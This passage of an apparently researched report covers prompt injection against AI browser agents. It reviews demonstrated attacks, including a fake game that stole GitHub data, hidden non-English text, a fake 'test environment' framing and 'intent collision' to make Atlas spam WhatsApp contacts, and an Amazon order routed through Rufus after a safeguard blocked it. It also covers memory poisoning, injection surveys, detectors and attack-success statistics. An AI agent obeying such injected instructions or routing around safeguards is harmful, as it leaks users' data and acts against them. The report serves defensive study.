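| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

Harper also reports in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* that only Atlas had a fix. The repository was the victim's own, and the agent could open it because the victim had logged in. Harper misses this when he calls the repository malicious. LayerX doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or why Anthropic's patch failed.

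LayerX recommends that the browser ask the user before an agent reads anything on a logged-in site. This might well have stopped this attack, because a question about copying data from GitHub would look odd to someone who had asked for help with a puzzle.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

LayerX's test depended on deceiving the model. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington instead assumed that some injection would eventually succeed and asked what else would stop the agent from moving data between sites. They tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results at a workshop on 26 April.

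The researchers built test pages containing facts about a fictional person named Alice. One page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it displayed a page from another site, which said she liked horses. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They used similar pages to test whether the agent could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether it would type into a form.

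The researchers counted a single success as proof that an agent could perform an action. When an agent failed, they tried at least three more times in a new chat. Repeated failures are harder to interpret, because the software may have made the action impossible or the model may have declined it. Only a software restriction is dependable protection, since the model might respond differently to another wording.

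| Browser agent | Read frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed instructions on a page | Used chats from other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
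| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The researchers consider Atlas, Chrome, Claude and Comet exposed because their agents can both read another site's content and type it where an attacker can collect it. In the final tests, Atlas read no frames when it was outside agent mode, and it asked for permission to switch modes before typing.

Sites that hold private data usually block other sites from displaying them in a frame, or the browser withholds the user's login there. This limits attacks in which a hostile page frames a bank's page and instructs the agent to summarize everything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry more about the reverse, in which an advertisement in a frame on a webmail page instructs the agent to copy the email around it. Advertisers control frames on millions of ordinary pages.

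Atlas in agent mode and Claude also read a password that the page displayed only as dots. Because Claude runs as a browser extension with access to every site, it could also run scripts in any page, including frames from other sites. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the page containing the frame, though only after the user confirmed the action. In an accompanying FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn users about Claude for Chrome in particular.

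Edge, Leo and Firefox did better mainly because their agents could do less. When a user clicks a button to summarise a page in Firefox AI Mode, the browser writes a prompt containing the page's main text and shows it to the user. The prompt contains no trace of the page's frames. As far as the tests could determine, Edge's Copilot and Brave's Leo received no frame content either. Neither would type into a page.

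These limits are cruder than the same-origin policy, because they also exclude frames from the page's own site. Edge was also inconsistent, since it was the only product to read tabs from several sites without asking the user. An attacker with a hostile page would have gained little from this, but only because Copilot could not act on pages.

The good results are for the early 2026 versions. Leo's result does not cover Brave's separate browsing agent, which Brave had not yet released on all channels. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research with gifts. But the researchers published their test pages and prompts, so anyone with two web domains can repeat the tests.

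### A false fact that outlives the page

An agent that remembers earlier chats can carry text between sites long after the user has closed a page. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet what it knew about Alice's favourite animals. It listed seven that it had collected from past conversations and pages on different sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain how an attacker could use this. Suppose the user visits a fake copy of their bank's website, which lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the page as a fraud at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent finds the false one in its memory without the context that marked it as suspicious. This attack needs no prompt injection, because the page only has to make a false statement.

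An agent's memory could also help an injection succeed. The University of Washington's announcement gives the example of a Reddit page that tells the agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit to Reddit. The agent might refuse at first, but later treat the instruction as its own note if its memory no longer records that the instruction came from the page.

The researchers tested neither scenario, but they did see the mixing of sources that both would require. When they asked ChatGPT in Atlas to remember two tabs by name, it sometimes answered with information from pages it had visited earlier.

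### The objection that nobody had shown a complete attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one complete data theft on Atlas in agent mode. Their page displayed a page from another site in a frame. The agent summarised both pages and typed the summary into a text box, and their page automatically sent the text to their server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the framed page stealing data from the page around it.

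OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Accounts differ on whether Perplexity gave the same reason. The paper attributes it to OpenAI alone, while the Hungarian news site Origo attributes it to both companies. The university says only that both declined the report.

OpenAI had a point about Atlas, because the study doesn't show that a hostile page could deceive it during an ordinary task. The paper calls the injection in its demonstration "simplified". In the separate test of whether agents would follow a page's instructions, the user's prompt told the agent to take any action the page specified, so Atlas was partly obeying its user.

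But the researchers were testing the defences around the model, and on Atlas they found none that stopped the transfer. Private data stayed on its own site only if the model recognised the attack, and OpenAI had written in December that it did not expect to solve prompt injection completely. OpenAI had also already received the missing part, a working injection, from LayerX in October 2025, and Zenity sent another in January 2026.

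The objection was stronger for Comet, where the researchers' simple injection failed and they completed no theft. Wang, Chen and colleagues later supplied the missing evidence with manually written injections that made Comet copy private data from one site to another in most of their runs.

### A newsletter sign-up that messages every contact

In August 2026, Zenity presented its attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser Zenity had tested. OpenAI had denied the browser's agent access to files and services on the user's computer, blocked some pages, and made the agent ask before taking sensitive actions.

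The attack began when the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter linked from a post on X. Zenity had placed a comment under the post, and SecurityWeek reports that this comment sent Atlas to a page with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp's website, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a message to everyone on it.

Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* describes how Zenity got past the safeguards. The researchers apparently avoided English in the hidden text because Atlas's filters checked only for threats written in English. They also told the agent that it was working in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. Like LayerX's game, this led the model to treat its actions as having no real consequences.

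Zenity calls its main technique "intent collision". The hidden instructions combined the user's real request with the attacker's, so the extra actions looked like part of signing up. A model that checks each step against the user's goal could then accept a step it would reject if it appeared alone. Noma had done something simpler in GitLost by opening its request with "Additionally".

The message invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter, so the attack could spread. It would spread automatically only through contacts who asked a vulnerable agent to sign them up while logged in to WhatsApp. Everyone else would receive an unwanted message from a friend, which is still a good way to get people to open a harmful link. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent used the account as its owner would.

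### An order placed through Amazon's assistant

In Zenity's other demonstration, a planted comment led Atlas to Amazon, where the user had signed in. Atlas put a tablet in the cart and added the attacker's shipping address. When it tried to complete the purchase, OpenAI's safeguards stopped it.

Atlas then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to Gulf News, Zenity did not have to deceive Rufus. The request came from the customer's signed-in session and was for something customers normally want.

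OpenAI's safeguard covered the purchase button, but Rufus offered another way to buy. A browser vendor can't list every such route, because any website can add an assistant with its own powers. Amazon was better placed to close this route. If Rufus had prepared the order and left the customer to press the usual button, OpenAI's safeguard would have applied to the agent.

### OpenAI's reply and the end of Atlas

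Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. SecurityWeek writes that OpenAI acknowledged the report, but that the attack has no easy patch because it uses abilities the agent is supposed to have. According to Gulf News's summary of its reply, OpenAI called prompt injection an active area of research and said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year. The same protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app.

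Gulf News doesn't say what the updates changed or whether Zenity repeated its attacks afterwards. The updates may have stopped both demonstrated attacks but not reworded versions of them. OpenAI had already been training Atlas against attacks written by another model.

By then, OpenAI had announced that it would shut down Atlas, the product Zenity attacked, on 9 August, days after the conference, and move its users to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and to the desktop app. The same kind of agent will remain available in other products. An extension isn't necessarily safer, since Claude's extension can run scripts on every site.

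The Atlas cases came from a larger study in which, Gulf News reports, Zenity found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Zenity's *Agentic Browsers* claims complete attacks on all five companies' agents, ranging from data theft to running code on the victim's computer. Those agents include Edge with Copilot, so its good result at the University of Washington did not mean it was safe in other respects. Zenity sells security for AI agents and benefits from such a broad claim.

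Bargury (2026), Zenity's chief technology officer, argues in *PleaseFix* that the underlying faults are "design choices, not vulnerabilities". His examples include Claude's scripts and Comet's access to local files, and he says that vendors rely mainly on training the model to behave safely. His argument is too sweeping for Atlas, whose limits Zenity itself praised, but it fits the WhatsApp attack, where every site and tool worked as intended.

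Zenity's results are also evidence against relying on permission prompts, which LayerX had proposed. Zahn (2026) reports in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* that Zenity's researchers defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting.

### Labels that follow the data

Wang, Chen and colleagues base their software, SOPGuard, on the origin labels they propose. They count any case where an agent carries data from one site to another without the user's authorisation as a violation, whether or not an attacker caused it.

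They measured the problem with a benchmark built from mostly artificial web pages. In a typical run, the user first gives the agent a task on a page with private information, such as a pharmacy account. The user then asks for something harmless on a second site, such as a reply to a Reddit comment. The second site contains an injected instruction to reveal the private information from the first. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

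The researchers paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public page and ran each pair three times on the commercial browsers. Their published results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaks were most frequent on Google Forms, with 29 in 30 runs on Atlas, because the attacker writes the whole form and agents normally enter users' details in forms.

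These rates don't estimate a real user's risk, because in each run the user had just used the agent to handle the data the attacker wanted. But they show that model training alone left a wide gap in protection. A more persistent attacker would do better. On SeeAct, an older research agent, the rate in one combination rose from 42% to 84% after another model repeatedly improved the injections.

SOPGuard labels each piece of data the agent reads with the origin of its page. If the agent later summarises or calculates something from that data, the result inherits the label. When a result draws on several pages, its label is the set of all their origins:

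*O*(*d*) = { *o*(*w*ⱼ) : *j* ∈ *J* }

Here *d* is the new data, and *J* identifies the pages that contributed to it. An average of several bank balances, for instance, still has the bank's label even though the number appears on no page. Before the agent types *d* into a page *w*ₖ, SOPGuard compares the labels. It stops the action and asks the user if

some *o* in *O*(*d*) differs from *o*(*w*ₖ).

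Finding *J* is the difficult part. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier data it used, because labeling every result with every site the agent had visited would make almost any typing cause an alarm. The researchers scored the answers by dividing the number of correctly named origins by the number of distinct origins in the true and predicted sets combined. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored lower, so the method may not suit weak models.

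### What SOPGuard stops, and what it costs

The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and its violation rate on the benchmark fell to zero. BrowserOS did about as well as before on four sets of ordinary tasks. For example, its score on Mind2Web with GPT-5.4 went from 0.328 to 0.324, a difference that could be chance. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the extra questions to the model make the browser more expensive to run.

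SOPGuard allows every legitimate task, but some need approval first. For example, the agent stops and waits if the user asks it to send a shipping address from a shop's website to a friend on Discord. It would also stop whenever a user wanted it to copy details from an email into a booking form, which is a common reason to use such an agent.

The researchers also don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the violation rate would be zero even if users approved every theft. The study didn't test how people respond to the warnings. Brave had decided against permission requests for each site because people learn to click through them, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research with the same finding. SOPGuard has an advantage over such requests because it asks only when data is about to cross between sites, and it names both sites.

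Relying on the model to help label text is another weak point, because a page that can deceive the model might also deceive it about where the text came from. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried such attacks in 100 cases. Handwritten attacks barely changed the violation rate, and automatically improved ones raised it slightly. The attacker has to make the model both leak the data and mislabel it, which is harder than doing either alone. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

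Detecting hostile pages instead worked poorly in their tests, where none of the five detectors had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of harmless ones, depending on the site.

If SOPGuard traced the data correctly, it should have interrupted the summer's attacks on Atlas. In BioShocking, the agent typed credentials from GitHub into the game. The WhatsApp message and the Amazon delivery address both came from the attacker's page. But SOPGuard's check applies when the agent types text, so it wouldn't stop a deceived agent from clicking a button that deletes something on another site. The paper also doesn't describe a check on the URLs an agent opens, and Brave's screenshot attack on Comet used a URL to send out an email address.

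### Chrome's limit on which sites an agent may use

Google had published a different approach for Chrome in December 2025. Its "Agent Origin Sets" are meant to restrict the agent to sites related to its current task. By contrast, SOPGuard lets the agent read anything and intervenes when data is about to be sent to another site.

An agent signing up for a newsletter doesn't need WhatsApp or Amazon, and an agent solving a puzzle doesn't need the employer's GitHub repository. Correctly limiting the agent to the sites its task requires would therefore have prevented all three attacks without asking the user anything. It would also prevent harmful clicks on unrelated sites, which SOPGuard doesn't check.

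The protection then depends on how the browser decides that a site is related. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that Google's description doesn't make clear how the browser decides this or how well the decision resists hostile text. Zenity's intent collision targets this kind of judgement by making an unrelated site look like part of the user's task. Choosing the set of related sites from the user's request, before the agent reads any page, would resist that better, but many tasks lead to sites that can't be identified at the start.

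Chrome's approach also can't separate two sites that a task needs. If the user asks the agent to read an email and then answer a question on a forum, both sites belong in the set, and an attacker could still use an injection on the forum to request the contents of the mailbox. SOPGuard would label the text as coming from the mail service and ask the user for approval. In the University of Washington's tests, Gemini in Chrome read frames from other sites without special permission, so being on the same page seems to have been enough to give it access.

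In other designs, the AI company or the website decides what the agent may do. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks, which protects those sites reliably but makes the agent useless there. The research system ceLLMate enforces rules that each website supplies for visiting agents. Website owners know best which actions are dangerous, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that web developers have to write the rules and get them right.

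Google's design and SOPGuard could work together, since Google's design limits which sites the agent can access and SOPGuard checks what the agent moves between them. Neither is built for an injection that stays on a single site, such as a product review that leads a shopping agent to buy the wrong item.

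## September 2025 to October 2026: injections found on live websites and how often they work

The attacks on browser agents in the summer of 2026 were demonstrations by security researchers, but other people have also put instructions for AI systems on ordinary websites. Since late 2025, several groups have searched for these injections and found thousands, most of them crude. When researchers replayed real injections against current models, few achieved the attacker's goal, but many more succeeded when the attacker could revise the wording.

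### What people put on live websites

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. Software first selected pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Gemini then judged the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People checked the results.

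Many of the real injections were pranks, such as a hidden request to change the AI's tone, or served the site owner's interests. Some owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or add context to a summary. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and its post reports no victims.

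Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The archive omits most social media and pages behind a login, and searching for familiar phrases misses injections worded differently. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates Google's post to 23 April 2026. It is right that people now try prompt injection outside laboratories, but "real abuse" suggests harm, and Google found only attempts.

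In the same week, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described injections on live sites that were meant to commit fraud, destroy data, steal API keys or overload AI systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded from the two reports that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Ten examples can't show how fast that is happening, especially since Forcepoint, a security vendor, also searched for stock phrases.

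The most deliberate attack was on a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text on the page that told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The scammer included 24 versions of the injection, using tiny or transparent text, positions off the screen, several languages and various encodings, so that one might get through if a filter caught the others. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed AI ad reviewer.

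Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections across the sites it found. Some injections were meant to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a payment account. One instructed an AI to delete its database, and another, on a personal website, instructed recruiters' software to rate the site's owner "extremely qualified".

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now "actively" using a technique that used to be theoretical. Its evidence supports the claim that attackers are attempting injections, but not that the injections succeed. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which injections work. A hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, although a model that only summarises pages could not carry it out. Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples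 in it, similar to the harmless guidance Google found.

### About one page in 100,000

The best published estimate of how common injections are comes from Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages:

11,700 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Many of these injections had aims other than theft, such as disrupting AI systems, improving someone's reputation, protecting content from copying and detecting bots. A few templates accounted for most cases, so the total overstates how many people were inventing attacks. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code.

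The researchers also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, giving them pages in four formats. The highest rate of compliance with the injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models given plain text. Compliance was lower when the format preserved the page's structure, which can show a model that a sentence comes from a code comment rather than the article.

The estimate counts addresses, but some addresses get more visits than others. An injection in a comment on one popular forum thread could reach more agents than injections on thousands of abandoned blogs. Such a survey also provides little evidence about injections in private email and shared documents.

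### How researchers built BrowseSafe++

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, built a collection of real injections for *BrowseSafe++*. They started with Perplexity's records of pages that a deployed agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026.

| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates that a classifier flagged or that contained suspicious phrases | 1,152,315 |
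| After removal of duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Judged to contain an injection | 58,036 |
| After rewriting to remove private information | 48,092 |
| After checks in every page format | 33,561 |
| After final checks | 32,187 |

The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. Another model then replaced names, addresses and brands with fictional ones but left the injection unchanged, and people inspected about a tenth of the results.

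Each attacked page has a clean copy, which is the same page without the injection, so a detector can't score well by learning, for example, that forum threads are more often hostile than news articles. The researchers stored every page as HTML, simplified Markdown text, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They also kept 6,488 pairs based on an earlier benchmark, which brought the total to 38,675.

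The 58,036 injected pages make up 5.3% of the candidates after removal of duplicates. This is not the share of web pages that are hostile, because a classifier had already flagged about 603,000 of the candidates as likely attacks, and the rest were a sample of pages with suspicious phrases, limited to 3,000 a day. Calculating the share would require the total number of pages the agent read, which the paper doesn't give. Even then, it would cover only pages that this agent's users asked about, and would leave out any injections that both the classifier and the phrase search missed.

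The dates of the injections don't show a trend either, because the amount of data the researchers collected varied. They counted 13,500 distinct injections from the last quarter of 2025 and 3,761 from July to late September 2026. They did find 133 new combinations of attack type, position and goal in 2026, in addition to the 481 already seen.

In about 31% of the attacked pages, the injection is in the body of a shared document or a message, which a public archive mostly lacks. Only a few injections are in code comments or hidden text, in contrast to the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. Part of that difference arises because the researchers who built this collection required each injection to appear in all four formats, including the screenshot, and moved it or dropped the page if it didn't.

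### How false alarms swamp a detector

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a set of two small detectors, and kept 9,175 for testing. The text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 14.32%. The published accuracy figures imply that BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of attacked pages and Astra about 96.5%.

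These tests used equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, whereas nearly all the pages a real agent reads are clean. If *p* is the share of pages that are hostile, *r* the share of hostile pages the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then the chance that a flagged page is hostile is

*P* = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, which is ten times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found. An agent that reads a million pages would then encounter 100 hostile ones.

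| | BrowseSafe-Guard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages caught, out of 100 | 98 | 96 or 97 |
| Clean pages flagged, out of 999,900 | about 13,500 | about 143,200 |
| Chance that a flagged page is hostile | 0.72% | 0.07% |

Even with the better detector, about 138 of every 139 warnings would be false. If one page in 100,000 were hostile, only about one warning in 1,400 would be right. Such a detector can still be useful if false alarms do little harm, for instance if they only trigger a second check. If every alarm interrupts the user, people will learn to dismiss them, as Brave found with repeated warnings. If the browser blocks every flagged page, it would wrongly block one or two of every 100 clean pages an agent reads with BrowseSafe-Guard, and about 14 with Astra.

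Making a detector less sensitive lowers its false-positive rate but causes it to miss more attacks. On Markdown pages, BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 7.40% of clean pages and caught about 94% of attacks. A stricter threshold lowered those rates to 0.88% and about 84%. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar tradeoff on HTML pages, flagging 4.03% of clean pages and catching about 80% of attacks.

Perplexity has an interest in showing that its own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, beats its competitors' models, and the comparison favours it. Perplexity trained the detector on pages from the same collection as the test, but gave the other models only written instructions. The 1.35% figure also comes from the detector's best format. All the clean test pages are copies of pages that once contained an injection, so the rate in ordinary browsing could be higher or lower. The detector is much cheaper to run, at about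 $0.18 per 1,000 pages against at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

### Models that recognise an attack and still follow it

Chen and colleagues tested whether models that can identify an injection also ignore it. They gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice. In one test, they asked the model whether the page contained an attack. In the other, the model acted as an agent and carried out a user's task on the page.

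The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the detection test, so most of the failures weren't due to an inability to recognise the attack. The detection test asks the model only to look for manipulation, whereas in the task it is focused on completing the user's request.

The 74.15% is a share of the failures, and failure rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages and Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for Astra. Llama 3.1, a much older and smaller model, more often missed the attack.

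In this test, the researchers counted partial compliance, such as answering in a format the injection requested, as following the injection. The agent also had instructions not to pause for confirmation. In a separate experiment, where the researchers counted only cases that achieved the attacker's full goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks.

### Fixed injections and revised ones

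That separate experiment measured what an attacker gains by revising an injection. It used a tool called BrowseSafe-Adapt, which works in four steps:

1. It puts the original injection in a page and runs the agent on the user's task, in a sandbox with artificial files, messages and private data.
2. It checks the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox to see whether the attacker's goal was met.
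3. If the attack failed, one model studies the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrites the injection. The rewrite may change the wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
4. It restores the sandbox and tries again, up to 64 attempts in total.

The researchers ran this on 1,024 tasks against seven models. In the table, "answer" means the attacker wanted to change only what the agent told the user, and "state" means the attacker wanted the agent to change something in the application.

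| Model | Original injection | State goals, within 64 attempts | Answer goals, within 64 attempts | All goals, within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
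| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The success rate of the original injections is a poor measure of how well a model resists attack. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 resisted them better than Sonnet 5 did, but were far more vulnerable once the attacker could revise the injections. The people who wrote the originals didn't know which model would read them, so a low success rate mostly shows that the injections now on the web are weak.

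An attack with an answer goal can mislead someone, for example with a false phone number for a bank, but the user still has to act on the answer. When an attack with a state goal succeeds, the agent has already acted by changing the application's state. These attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7.90% of tasks with state goals, about a fifth of its rate for answer goals, while Kimi K2 was nearly as vulnerable to one type as to the other. The overall rates are closer to the answer figures because most tasks had answer goals.

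These rates are for an attacker with better access than most would have. After each failure, BrowseSafe-Adapt can analyse the agent's run and retry the same task from the same starting point. Someone attacking a public browser can practise on their own copy but would usually see less of what went wrong. The experiment also tested models in a sandbox rather than commercial browsers, which may add filters and ask the user for confirmation.

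The researchers then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so that the agent saw a notice instead of any page the detector flagged. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. Against an attacker who could revise, it did much less:

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
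| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector raised the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. That may deter someone who posts the same text everywhere, but it wouldn't stop anyone with a reason to persist. The detector also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by more than six percentage points. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks on application state, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

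### A public competition with 464 participants

People can also find attacks that automated methods miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the British and American government AI institutes and with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants attacked 13 models in scenarios covering coding agents, agents with specialised tools and agents that control a screen. For an attack to count, the agent generally had to carry out the harmful action and conceal this from the user in its final reply.

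Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against agents that control a screen, which are the closest to AI browsers, an average of 3.13% of attempts succeeded, with rates of 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. They also kept finding successful attacks on every model at a fairly steady pace until the competition ended.

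The most widely successful attack was a template that told the agent it was in a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. LayerX's game and Zenity's fake test environment had used much the same idea against browsers. Attacks that worked on stronger models also tended to work on weaker ones. Those that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

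Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Someone posting an injection on a forum usually has neither advantage. But the agent got only one turn, so participants could not deceive it gradually. The models are now old, and most ran without extended reasoning.

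### The figures that vendors publish

AI companies now report injection tests of their own, but a success rate means little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Anthropic's results for earlier Claude models show how much both can matter:

| Agent and model | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Model only | 8.0% |
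| Browser, Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Screen control, Opus 4.6 | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Screen control, Opus 4.6 | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Screen control, Opus 4.6 | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

The browser figures come from Anthropic, which used an adaptive attacker. The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. They reduced the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5.

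VentureBeat took the screen-control figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 (a system card is the testing report a company publishes with a model). These figures aren't comparable with the browser rates, because Anthropic calculated the browser rates as the share of all attacks that succeeded, while the figures for 200 attempts show how often at least one attempt succeeded. Results for one kind of agent also don't carry over to another. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

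The best result so far is in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. No attack on its browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also lists browser use among the areas where resistance to injection improved most over Opus 4.8. The Decoder describes the result as resistance in Anthropic's own software, so protections around the model may have contributed to it.

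This evidence is too weak to call the problem "solved". Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.9%, by the formula Isbarov and colleagues used for their pipeline tests. The scenarios also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

A broader test of agents in the same card, a benchmark from Gray Swan, allows some comparison between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results for an attacker with up to 15 attempts:

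| Model | Company | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time. The actual rate was 2.0%, which suggests that some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and that some resist however often the attacker tries.

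Anthropic published this comparison and did best in it, but Claude models were also the hardest to deceive in the competition, whose paper has authors from several rival companies. Newer models have appeared since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month.

Two of the models in the table were also tested in the BrowseSafe++ experiment and did much worse there. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 30.66% of tasks, compared with 5.9% in the table, and against GPT-5.5 in 65.23%, compared with 20.8%. The BrowseSafe++ attacker had 64 attempts instead of 15 and rewrote the injection after studying each failure, and most of its goals required only a changed answer. For attacks that had to change something in the application, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 7.90%, even with 64 attempts.
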